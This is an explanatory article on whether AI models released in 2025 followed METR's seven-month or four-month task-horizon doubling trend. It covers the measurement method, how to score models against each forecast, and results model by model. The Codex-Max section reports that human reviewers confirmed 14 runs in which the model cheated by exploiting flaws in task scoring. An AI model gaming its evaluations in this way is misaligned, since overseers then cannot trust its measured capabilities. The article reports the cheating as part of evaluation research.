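# Did later AI models follow the seven-month or the four-month task-horizon trend?

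## What is a task horizon, and what did the two forecasts say?

The task-completion time horizon, or task horizon, measures AI capability in units of human working time. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025. A model with a horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert an hour, however long the model takes. Because the unit stays the same from year to year, one chart can compare GPT-2, a 2019 language model with a horizon of about two seconds, with the models of early 2025, which had horizons of up to about an hour.

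On that chart, the horizon of the best models grew exponentially, doubling at roughly regular intervals. METR fitted a line to the whole period since 2019 and found a doubling time of about seven months. When it fitted a line to the models of 2024 and early 2025 alone, it found a shorter doubling time, which people usually round to four months. Extending these lines past the data gives two forecasts. The slow trend, which doubles every seven months, multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while the fast trend, which doubles every four months, multiplies it by eight.

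### From timed humans to a horizon

To measure the length of a task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish it as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. METR researcher David Rein said on the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that METR chose the geometric mean because some people take far longer than others, and it did not want the slowest to dominate the estimate. METR excludes failed attempts. Rein acknowledged that failures are also evidence of a task's difficulty, but said that using them well would take more attempts per task.

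The AI model then tries the same tasks inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and shows it the results. In the founding paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, ran each model about eight times per task and marked every run as a success or a failure, with the pass mark set at human performance. For each model they then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

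p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

For example, the fit gave h = 39 minutes for o1, a model OpenAI released in December 2024. Horizons at 80% reliability are four to six times shorter than horizons at 50%. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86 with natural logarithms, and the curve predicts 80% success on tasks that take humans 8 minutes, 50% at 39 minutes and 20% at three and a quarter hours. With this β, each doubling of the human time reduces the odds of success to about 55% of what they were.

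That last property is an assumption, and it does not hold everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's later data with a curve that could bend. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, but outside that range METR's straight line was close to right. Difficulty therefore rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases in task length.

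Single horizons are also rough because few tasks lie near the crossing point. The March 2025 figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released that February, was 59 minutes. Yet *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four. The failures on the longer tasks lowered the whole curve. METR later estimated the model's horizon at 56 minutes on the same tasks and 60 on an enlarged set, which are small changes for this measure.

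METR reports the uncertainty in a model's horizon as a 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data. To calculate it, METR randomly resamples its results 10,000 times, picking first families of related tasks, then tasks, then runs, and measures how much the estimate varies. The top of a single model's interval is often at least four times the bottom. The slope of the trend is much more certain. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon will be too long, but the doubling time will hardly change. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single model's estimate.

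### What the March 2025 paper measured

The original suite, which METR now labels Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1 for short), had 170 tasks from three sources:

- 66 "software atomic actions", single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names.
- 97 tasks from HCAST, METR's own collection of software tasks, ranging from one minute to 30 hours. One of about an hour asks for a script that converts data from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples.
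- 7 machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.

The researchers based the task lengths on more than 800 timed human attempts totaling 2,529 hours, but had to estimate the times for 21 HCAST tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks, adding some that take people longer.

The March paper measured 13 models and based its main trend on the 11 that were at the frontier when released, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-2 could not run in the scaffold, so METR scored it zero on every task longer than the atomic actions. Its two-second horizon and the early part of the chart generally rest almost entirely on tasks that take a few seconds.

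METR's exploratory work used only the longer tasks and only models from 2023 and 2024. The horizon doubled about every six months in that data, but about every three months when the researchers dropped the 2023 models. They concluded that no extrapolation from such a short record would be robust, so they wrote the short tasks, called atomic actions, to extend the record back to 2019. The seven-month trend therefore came from METR's effort to fix the instability of a short-term trend much like the four-month one.

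### The two fits

Kwa and colleagues got the seven-month figure by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. In the March 2025 version, the doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days, or roughly five and a half to eight months. The line fit the points closely, and horizons at 80% reliability doubled at almost the same rate. The interval accounts for chance variation in the tasks and runs, but not for a change in the trend itself. Kwa and colleagues considered such a change, along with doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, the larger source of uncertainty about the future.

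The second fit uses the six frontier models of 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper draws this line in an appendix chart but doesn't state its doubling time in the text. The text does give related figures, but they vary widely.

| Models in the fit | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2025 | all | 212 days |
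| 2023 to 2025, revised paper | without the atomic actions | 172 days |
| 2024 only, March 2025 version | all | 104 days |
| 2024 only, revised paper | all | 143 days |
| 2024 only, exploratory work | without the atomic actions | about three months |

Four months, about 122 days, is near the middle of the last three rows. Readers settled on that figure as a convention, and *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a 2026 LessWrong post, interprets the original report as meaning anything from three to five months.

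A rough check with the paper's own horizons shows that the doubling time depends heavily on the start date. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 with a horizon of 9 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February 2025 with 59 minutes. That is 2.7 doublings in a little over nine months, or one every three and a half months. If the count starts one model earlier, with the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the horizon grows from 8.6 to 59 minutes in almost sixteen months, and the doubling time is about five and a half months. The frontier had barely moved for half a year before GPT-4o, and a window that opens in 2024 leaves out most of that pause. Four of the six models also had horizons between 9 and 29 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult. This may account for some of the fast growth in 2024.

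METR acknowledges in the paper that it is much less confident in the 2024–2025 trend because that trend is based on only six models, and that the apparent acceleration could be noise.

### Why the choice between them matters

The paper used a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, as its benchmark for future AI. Its sensitivity example starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of that. With a doubling time of 218 days, AI would reach the benchmark in 4.8 years. This forecast is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting horizon. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years.

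Using the slow trend, the March paper forecast that AI would be able to complete month-long tasks in late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. The fit to recent models placed half the probability in 2027 and early 2028. METR's announcement of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gave the difference between the two forecasts as about 2.5 years.

METR expressed its confidence as a range, calling the overall trend "roughly correct, at around 1-4 doublings per year". That means a doubling time of between three and twelve months, or an annual increase of between twofold and sixteenfold. Both the slow trend (1.7 doublings a year) and the fast trend (three) fit inside this range. Later models were unlikely to fall outside such a wide range, so only the two specific trends are worth testing.

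### The case for each trend

The slow trend is supported by a longer record. Over six years the horizon grew from seconds to an hour, and one trend line fit the whole period despite several changes in how companies built their models. Having more data points over a longer span also makes the slope less sensitive to any single release. Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility that the gains since 2024 came from easy early wins in a new kind of training, in which case growth would slow again once companies had used them up. They also expected limits on computing power to slow growth, though algorithmic improvements might offset part of the effect.

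Supporters of the fast trend answer that the years of GPT-2 and GPT-3, when models did little beyond continuing a text, are poor evidence about agents that run code and correct their own mistakes. METR itself wrote that there were reasons to think recent trends more predictive than those from before 2024. The main one is that companies had begun to train models with reinforcement learning on outcomes, which rewards a model when the end result of a long series of actions is right. This is close to the skill the horizon measures, and METR judged that such training was more likely to raise the growth rate above its 2019–2024 level than to leave it there.

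Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, leaned towards the four-month trend in the comments on the paper's LessWrong copy. He wrote that the trend "probably sped up in 2024" and that, if the newer pace held, AI would reach 50% success on 167-hour tasks in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in the same thread that both straight-line forecasts were too cautious because the doubling time itself should shrink as models improve. Kwa largely agreed, but said that he and his co-authors had thought such a forecast too speculative for an academic paper, and that the dates from the two straight lines already roughly bracketed their uncertainty.

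### What was public, and when

METR's announcement of 19 March 2025 included both the seven-month figure and the 2.5-year difference. The update log on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements, lists the first later frontier models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April. Both forecasts were therefore public before METR had published a horizon for any model that could test them.

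The revised paper includes o3 in the long-run fit, which shortens the doubling time from 212 to 207 days, and it counts seven frontier models since 2024 instead of six. Because the revised fit includes o3, a test of the forecasts against o3 has to use the March figures. This is simple for the slow trend, which was published as 212 days with an interval around it, but the fast trend was published as a line on a chart and a difference in years. The March text's doubling time of 104 days multiplies the horizon by more than eleven in a year, while the usual four months multiplies it by eight, so a model can fall short of the 104-day trend and still beat the four-month one.

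## How can a later model be scored against the two forecasts?

A projection needs a starting horizon and a doubling time. If H0 is the horizon of the starting model and D is the doubling time, then t days after that model's release the trend predicts a horizon of

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, is the obvious starting model. It was the newest model in both of METR's March 2025 fits, and its 56-minute horizon on the original suite was the longest at the time. D is 213 days for the seven-month trend and 122 days for the four-month trend.

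The March paper gives a doubling time of 104 days for the models of 2024 alone, but two other sources support 122 days, or about four months. METR's later *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling every seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's TH1 results, lists horizons with release dates, and a straight line through the six frontier models from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a doubling time of 120 days.

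The next step is to compare the measured horizon with the predicted one, in doublings:

error = log2(measured horizon / predicted horizon)

An error of +1 means the horizon was twice as long as predicted, −1 means half as long, and 0 means the prediction was exact. If errors were measured in minutes, the latest models would dominate the comparison, because a 30-minute miss is large against a prediction of one hour but trivial against one of twelve hours. Multiplying the error by D, the doubling time in days, gives the number of days by which a model was ahead of or behind the trend.

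Scoring a model this way requires a doubling to mean roughly the same thing at every point on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that it doesn't between 2 and 30 minutes, but every projection from Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts above that range.

A second measure does without the forecasts. The implied doubling time is the value of D at which the projection would have hit the model exactly:

implied doubling time = t / log2(H / H0)

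The implied doubling time is easier to read than an error in doublings, but it can become extremely large when a model is barely better than the starting one, and it makes no sense for a weaker model. DeepSeek V3's March 2025 version came out 28 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had a shorter horizon, 23 minutes, so its implied doubling time is minus 22 days.

### GPT-5 as a worked example

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 164 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two predictions are:

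- slow trend: 56 × 2^(164/213) ≈ 95 minutes
- fast trend: 56 × 2^(164/122) ≈ 142 minutes

METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 138 minutes on TH1, which is 0.53 doublings above the slow trend's forecast and 0.04 doublings below the fast trend's. GPT-5 was almost four months ahead of the slow trend and five days behind the fast one. Its horizon was 2.46 times the starting horizon, or 1.30 doublings in 164 days, which implies a doubling time of 126 days, just over four months.

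Others reached a similar figure at the time. Two weeks after the release, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

The point estimate clearly favours the fast trend, but the confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes contains both predictions. With the starting horizon held at 56 minutes, the lower end implies a doubling time of 19 months and the upper end a little over two months.

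### How long the forecasts take to come apart

The four-month trend adds a quarter of a doubling each month and the seven-month trend adds a seventh, so the gap between them grows by 1/4 − 1/7, or about 0.107 doublings a month.

| Time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Slow trend | Fast trend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 68 minutes | 79 minutes | 1.16 |
| 5.4 months (GPT-5) | 95 minutes | 142 minutes | 1.5 |
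| 9.3 months (early December 2025) | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 2 |
| 18.7 months (mid-September 2026) | 5.9 hours | 23.7 hours | 4 |

A single measurement may be too imprecise to tell the two forecasts apart. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. If a model lands exactly on the four-month trend, a factor-of-two interval around it still contains the seven-month trend's prediction until early December 2025. If the model lands midway between the two trends, the interval contains both predictions until September 2026.

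An "on-trend" result can fit both forecasts. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, almost nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the forecasts were 134 minutes on the seven-month trend and 257 minutes on the four-month trend. METR called the improvement on-trend, but its interval of 75 to 350 minutes included both numbers.

Models released within two months of the starting point hardly test the forecasts. For o3, released 51 days after it, the slow trend predicts 66 minutes and the fast trend 75. Even a 20% error would exceed that difference, and METR wrote in its January note that it is pointless to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

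The interval for one model somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because errors that the task suite causes in both horizons largely cancel in their ratio. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. It found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation tried.

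But an error cancels only if it affects both models alike. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon depends mostly on tasks of a few hours or less, while later models' horizons depend increasingly on very long ones. METR had timed humans on 5 of the 31 tasks in the TH1.1 suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the human times for the rest. If those estimates are too high, the later models' horizons are overstated while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hardly changes, so growth looks faster than it was. METR's January note credits this concern to a colleague, Tom Cunningham.

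The task suite also limits the comparison, since METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 60-minute horizon on that suite, so the four-month trend reaches 16 hours after four doublings, in late June 2026. A single model's score could therefore be used to distinguish the trends on TH1.1 for only about seven months, from December 2025 to June 2026. Scoring several models together helps less than if their scores were independent, because flaws in the shared tasks affect all of them.

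### Starting from a model or from a line

METR noted in the March paper that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was ahead of the long-run trend. A straight line through the 11 frontier models listed in *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces the paper's doubling time of 212 days and gives a horizon of 41 minutes on the day Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. The model's measured horizon of 56 minutes is nearly half a doubling higher. Projecting from the line therefore gives predictions about a quarter lower than projecting from the model at the same doubling rate.

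GPT-2 and GPT-3 add a further complication. Some critics consider them irrelevant to modern agents, and because they are the oldest points they pull hard on the slope. Without them, the line through the other nine models has a doubling time of 181 days and passes through 48 minutes on the starting date. The line through the six most recent models, by contrast, runs close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes. This is what each choice does to the score of GPT-5, which METR measured at 138 minutes:

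| Projection | Doubling time | Prediction for GPT-5 | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 213 days | 95 minutes | +0.53 |
| Slow, along the line through 11 models | 212 days | 70 minutes | +0.99 |
| Same line without GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 181 days | 90 minutes | +0.61 |
| Fast, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 122 days | 142 minutes | −0.04 |
| Fast, along the line through 6 models | 120 days | 156 minutes | −0.18 |

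GPT-5 is closer to the fast trend in every case, but the slow trend's error almost doubles when the projection follows the long-run line. For a model nearer the middle of the two forecasts, the choice of projection can change which trend is closer. METR's later TH1 figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 173 minutes. Projecting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the slow trend predicts 134 minutes and the fast trend 257, so the slow trend is closer. The two fitted lines predict 98 and 284 minutes, and the fast trend is slightly closer by ratio. With the 162 minutes that METR first published, the slow trend is closer under both methods.

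The fairer starting point depends on why Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the line. If it was luck, for example because the tasks suited the model, then starting from that model's result makes both predictions too high and makes later progress look slower than it was. If growth had sped up, then starting from the line counts against the slow trend a miss that had already happened when METR published the forecast. The comparison would then not be a pure out-of-sample test, which uses only data that did not exist when the forecast was made.

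Starting both forecasts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is the better test of growth after March 2025, but any error in that horizon carries over into every later score. If it had been 41 minutes, with GPT-5's still at 138, the implied doubling time would be 94 days instead of 126. The error matters less over time because it stays fixed while the gap between the forecasts grows. That gap takes nearly five months to reach half a doubling.

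### What to fix before looking at the results

The numbers above show how many choices can change a score. A fair test settles them before the results are in:

- The starting model, its release date and the two doubling times. An error of one month in a date costs a seventh of a doubling on the slow trend and a quarter on the fast one.
- The suite and the version of the analysis. On TH1.1, METR measured GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60. The predictions become 102 and 152 minutes, and GPT-5 goes from level with the fast trend to half a doubling ahead of it. Mixing suites, with a start from one and a result from the other, is worse still. The analysis can also change under a fixed suite. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling,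 or three months of separation between the trends.
- The reliability level. At 80% reliability the March paper put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 15 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that relayed METR's results, gives 25 minutes for GPT-5. The slow trend predicts 26 minutes and the fast trend 38, so the model that matched the fast trend at 50% matches the slow one at 80%. The 50% level is the safer choice for the main score, since METR's March note found that other reasonable curves could double a recent model's 80% horizon but lower its 50% horizon by at most 35%.
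- Which models count. Including every release brings in models like DeepSeek V3, which were never near the frontier. Counting only record-setting models, those with the longest horizon so far at release, avoids this, but it favours models whose measurement happened to come out high.
- The error measure and what counts as a win. Averaging signed errors lets a large overshoot cancel a large undershoot, while averaging their absolute size does not. A tally of which trend each model was nearer to gives o3 the same weight as a model released a year later, so a tally should leave out models from before the predictions were a full doubling apart.

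Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, specified most of these terms in her own forecast. On 14 January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered the forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes her whole range from 15 to 40. She added that she did not take the 12 hours literally, and her forecast still had ten months left.

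## Which trend did the models of April to November 2025 follow?

All seven models in the table below had longer horizons than the slow trend predicted, and five of them were closer to the fast trend. But both predictions fall inside every model's confidence interval, and the implied doubling times range from 68 to 193 days.

The horizons, in minutes, are the TH1 figures METR listed in January 2026. The predictions start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes on 24 February 2025 and use doubling times of 213 and 122 days.

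| Model | Release (2025) | Measured horizon (95% interval) | Slow trend | Fast trend | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April | 94 (48–165) | 66 | 75 | 68 days |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May | 86 (44–144) | 74 | 92 | 141 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | 109 (48–235) | 87 | 121 | 141 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August | 138 (68–281) | 95 | 142 | 126 days |
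| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 29 September | 122 (59–252) | 113 | 192 | 193 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | 19 November | 173 (81–411) | 134 | 257 | 165 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November | 289 (110–1,268) | 136 | 264 | 115 days |

The seven-month trend's predictions of task horizons were off by 0.45 doublings on average and were always too low. The four-month trend's predictions were off by 0.28 doublings on average and were usually too high.

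The slow trend's seven misses are weaker evidence against it than seven independent misses would be, because all seven predictions start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon. If that model's true horizon had been 70 minutes, well inside its interval of 28 to 94 minutes, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been below the slow trend and Grok 4 exactly on it.

### April to July: o3 and a fast start

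METR published o3's horizon on the day OpenAI released the model. In the revised version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues reported that o3 lay above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, so a gap that large would rarely occur by chance if that trend still held. The result held when they gave models partial credit instead of a pass or a fail. They wrote that the result may imply a faster trend in 2024 and early 2025.

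That comparison uses the trend line through all frontier models since 2019. The March version of the line, extended to o3's release date, gives about 48 minutes, so o3 was nearly a full doubling above it. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already almost half a doubling above the same line, so a test starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts only the rest of o3's lead, about half a doubling. Without GPT-2 and GPT-3, the line gives 58 minutes and o3 is 0.7 doublings above it.

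The implied doubling time of 68 days is close to meaningless because so little time had passed since the starting model. If METR had measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 65 minutes instead of 56, the doubling time would be 96 days.

Claude Opus 4 came out five weeks after o3 with a shorter horizon, which METR first published as 80 minutes. In tdo's thread, one commenter called this minor good news because it looked more consistent with the slower trend from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The 80-minute figure was closer to the slow trend than to the fast one, by a tenth of a doubling. METR's later TH1 figure of 86 minutes is closer to the fast trend by about the same amount. Grok 4 set a new record in July, a seventh of a doubling below the fast trend and a third of a doubling above the slow one.

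That month METR also estimated horizons on other benchmarks in software, mathematics contests and science questions to check whether its own test was unusual. It found doubling times of two to six months and concluded that doubling roughly every four months on its own tasks was probably not an outlier. Progress elsewhere was uneven, with a doubling time of about three months on a mock mathematics contest and about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. The comparison suggests that the four-month pace was real for the period it covers. It is weak evidence about whether the pace continued, since much of the data came from the same generation of models as the fast trend.

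### August and September: GPT-5 and talk of a slowdown

GPT-5 was five days behind the four-month trend, but many people took it as a sign that progress was slowing because they had expected a result well above both trends.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt found the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. He wrote that such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. To get there from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, the horizon would have had to double every 53 days. GPT-5 was 1.8 doublings short of eight hours, and even the top of its interval was only 281 minutes. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from around 25% to around 15%.

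The forecast in *AI 2027* also drew criticism. tdo pointed out that one of its curves, on which the growth rate rises over time, reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. One of the forecasters replied that the curve was a simplified version of their original model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model's central fast trajectory. tdo was right about the published curve, since the best 80% horizons METR measured in November were about half an hour, three doublings below four hours.

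Greenblatt estimated that the task horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, which would make progress in 2025 perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. A simple calculation from the record horizons gives nearly the same figures. The doubling time is 135 days from o1 (39 minutes, December 2024) to GPT-5, and about 181 days from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to o1.

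His figure for 2024 is longer than the 143 days Kwa and colleagues give for 2024 models alone in their revised paper, probably because his count includes the pause before GPT-4o. He dates the acceleration to 2025, whereas METR finds that the faster pace began in 2024 and continued in 2025. The later models match the fast trend about equally well either way, but the two accounts differ on how long the faster pace had lasted, and so on how much to trust it.

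Greenblatt thought the data also fitted a third reading: a one-time jump with o3, followed by growth close to the historical rate. The growth after o3 supports this. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon grew from 94 to 138 minutes in 113 days, a doubling time of 204 days, which is close to the seven-month trend. But starting seven weeks earlier, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives a doubling time of 126 days, which is close to the four-month trend.

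For the following two years, he expected a doubling time of about 170 days, which is between the two forecasts. At that pace, the task horizon would reach two weeks around the start of 2028.

One commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that the four-month trend already reflected easy gains from reinforcement learning and from spending more computing power on each answer, so further gains of that kind would sustain the fast trend but not speed it up again. Others doubted that GPT-5 was OpenAI's best effort. Its price and speed suggested a fairly small model, and OpenAI, trying to serve hundreds of millions of users cheaply, might not have released the most capable system it could build. If they were right, GPT-5's result understated what was possible in August. Despite some readers' disappointment, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) stated that autonomous capabilities may have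 recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit the slow trend better than any other model that year. METR first estimated its time horizon at 113 minutes, exactly what the slow trend predicted and below GPT-5's. A commenter in tdo's thread concluded that the expected "faster exponential" had not held up. Another replied that this compared different companies' models. Sonnet is the smaller of Anthropic's two main lines, and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 68 minutes against 80 for Claude Opus 4. The second commenter estimated that if that ratio held, an unreleased Claude Opus 4.5 would match GPT-5 at a little over two hours. The objection was sound, but the estimate was less than half of what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 two months later.

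### November: two records in five days

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Both set a task-horizon record. Codex-Max was 0.37 doublings above the slow trend and 0.57 below the fast one. Opus 4.5 was more than one doubling above the slow trend and 0.13 above the fast one. The release dates cannot explain why only Opus 4.5 was above the fast trend, because over those five days the slow forecast rose by two minutes and the fast one by seven.

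Greenblatt's forecast, which started from GPT-5 and doubled every 170 days, reached a time horizon of about three and a half hours in late November. Codex-Max's horizon was 2 hours 53 minutes and Opus 4.5's was 4 hours 49 minutes, so his forecast fell roughly midway between them.

#### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR tested Codex-Max before its release, under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the report. The first published figure was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR described the model as an on-trend improvement over GPT-5, which is generous for this step alone, since growth from 138 to 173 minutes in 104 days implies a doubling only every ten and a half months. Other evidence also pointed to a mild improvement. METR ran the model five times on each of two software projects that would take a person more than 20 hours, and it failed every time, as GPT-5 had.

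Which trend Codex-Max fits better depends on how 14 runs are scored. METR counts a run as a failure if the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and human reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The midpoint between the two forecasts, on a ratio scale, was 3 hours 6 minutes, so Codex-Max was nearer the slow trend but would have been nearer the fast one if the cheating runs had counted as successes. METR judged the cheating unambiguous, so the lower figure is the right one to score.

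METR also found seven tasks that were broken or unclear. Without them, Codex-Max's horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes, which again is past the midpoint. But dropping the same tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon, by a similar 28%. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose by as much, both forecasts would rise with it and Codex-Max would stay nearer the slow trend.

#### Claude Opus 4.5

METR published Opus 4.5's horizon on 19 December. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that it was the highest so far, but that the horizon at 80% reliability was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

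The two figures come from one curve. Opus 4.5 did unusually well on long tasks for a model that still failed some shorter ones, so its success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer, which gave it a long 50% horizon but a short 80% horizon. Readers who broke the results down by length noticed that the model succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but on about half of those lasting four to sixteen. METR's formula assumes that success falls steadily with length, so the fitted curve smooths over this dip and recovery. The 289-minute estimate therefore depends heavily on a few long tasks, since TH1 had only 14 that take a person eight hours or more.

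The November result reverses at 80% reliability, where both models fell short of even the slow trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was around 15 minutes, from which the slow trend predicts about 36 minutes in late November and the fast trend about 70. Codex-Max reached about 30 minutes, and Opus 4.5, which beat the fast trend at 50%, reached 27. The 80% figures are more sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve than the 50% figures, so they are weaker evidence, but they are a reason not to read Opus 4.5's 50% score as a general leap in reliability.

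Opus 4.5's interval is also the widest in the table, from under two hours to 21. METR said the suite had too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit and that it would be surprised if the model's true horizon were above 20 hours. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) said that most of the tasks behind the horizon estimates take people eight hours or less, and that frontier models could already complete many of them. For the Codex-Max report, METR had worked out the highest score the suite could register by building an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had. That agent's horizon was about ten hours, half the top of Opus 4.5's interval.

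The bottom of Opus 4.5's interval, 110 minutes, is above the top of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, 94 minutes, so there is little doubt that the horizon grew substantially in nine months. But it is below the slow trend's prediction of 136 minutes, so Opus 4.5's result alone could not rule out the slow trend.

### What METR itself projected

METR made its own forecasts in 2025 to judge whether near-future models could become dangerous. Its GPT-5 report concluded that "further incremental development" was unlikely to create the risks METR studies, and defined the phrase as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. This forecast included no time horizon or date that could be checked later. In its Codex-Max report, METR admitted that defining a forecast by its outcome was circular, and said it would use calendar time or computing power from then on.

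The GPT-5 definition does give a way to judge the size of a step, with the 0.55 doublings of task horizon from o3 to GPT-5 as the limit. Codex-Max was 0.33 doublings above GPT-5, within the limit. Opus 4.5 was 1.07 doublings above GPT-5, almost twice the limit, though it was another company's model.

METR used Codex-Max to project a worst-case time horizon for OpenAI's models by April 2026. It resampled its data many times to get ranges of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models and plausible horizons for Codex-Max. It then projected each combination forward from 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI already had a model that strong internally. The worst case for each future date was the 97.5th percentile of the results, which came to 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR added that most ways of extrapolating kept the upper limit below 20 hours.

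The worst case in METR's projection was not far above the fast trend's forecast for April 2026, which was nine to eleven hours. The slow trend's forecast was less than four hours. In METR's projection, a continuation of the four-month pace was near the top of what to expect from OpenAI, but anyone who believed in the fast trend would have expected it.

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 14.5 hours. That was above METR's worst-case projection, two months before the projection's target date. After METR corrected its curve fitting in March, the estimate fell to 12 hours, about 10% below the worst case. The comparison is only indicative, because the projection was for OpenAI's models on TH1 and METR measured Opus 4.6 on the enlarged suite. Still, Opus 4.6 either passed or came close to a limit that models should have had about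 a one-in-forty chance of passing. METR had warned that it had been making such projections for only eight months and that the trend might prove less informative than it hoped.

### What the year supported

In January 2026, METR's fits to all its TH1 data gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 165 since 2023 and 109 since 2024. The last figure favors the four-month trend, but that fit includes the 2024 models from which METR derived the trend. A fairer test uses only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the five record-setting models after it: o3, Grok 4, GPT-5, Codex-Max and Opus 4.5. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their horizons gives a doubling time of 146 days, a little under five months.

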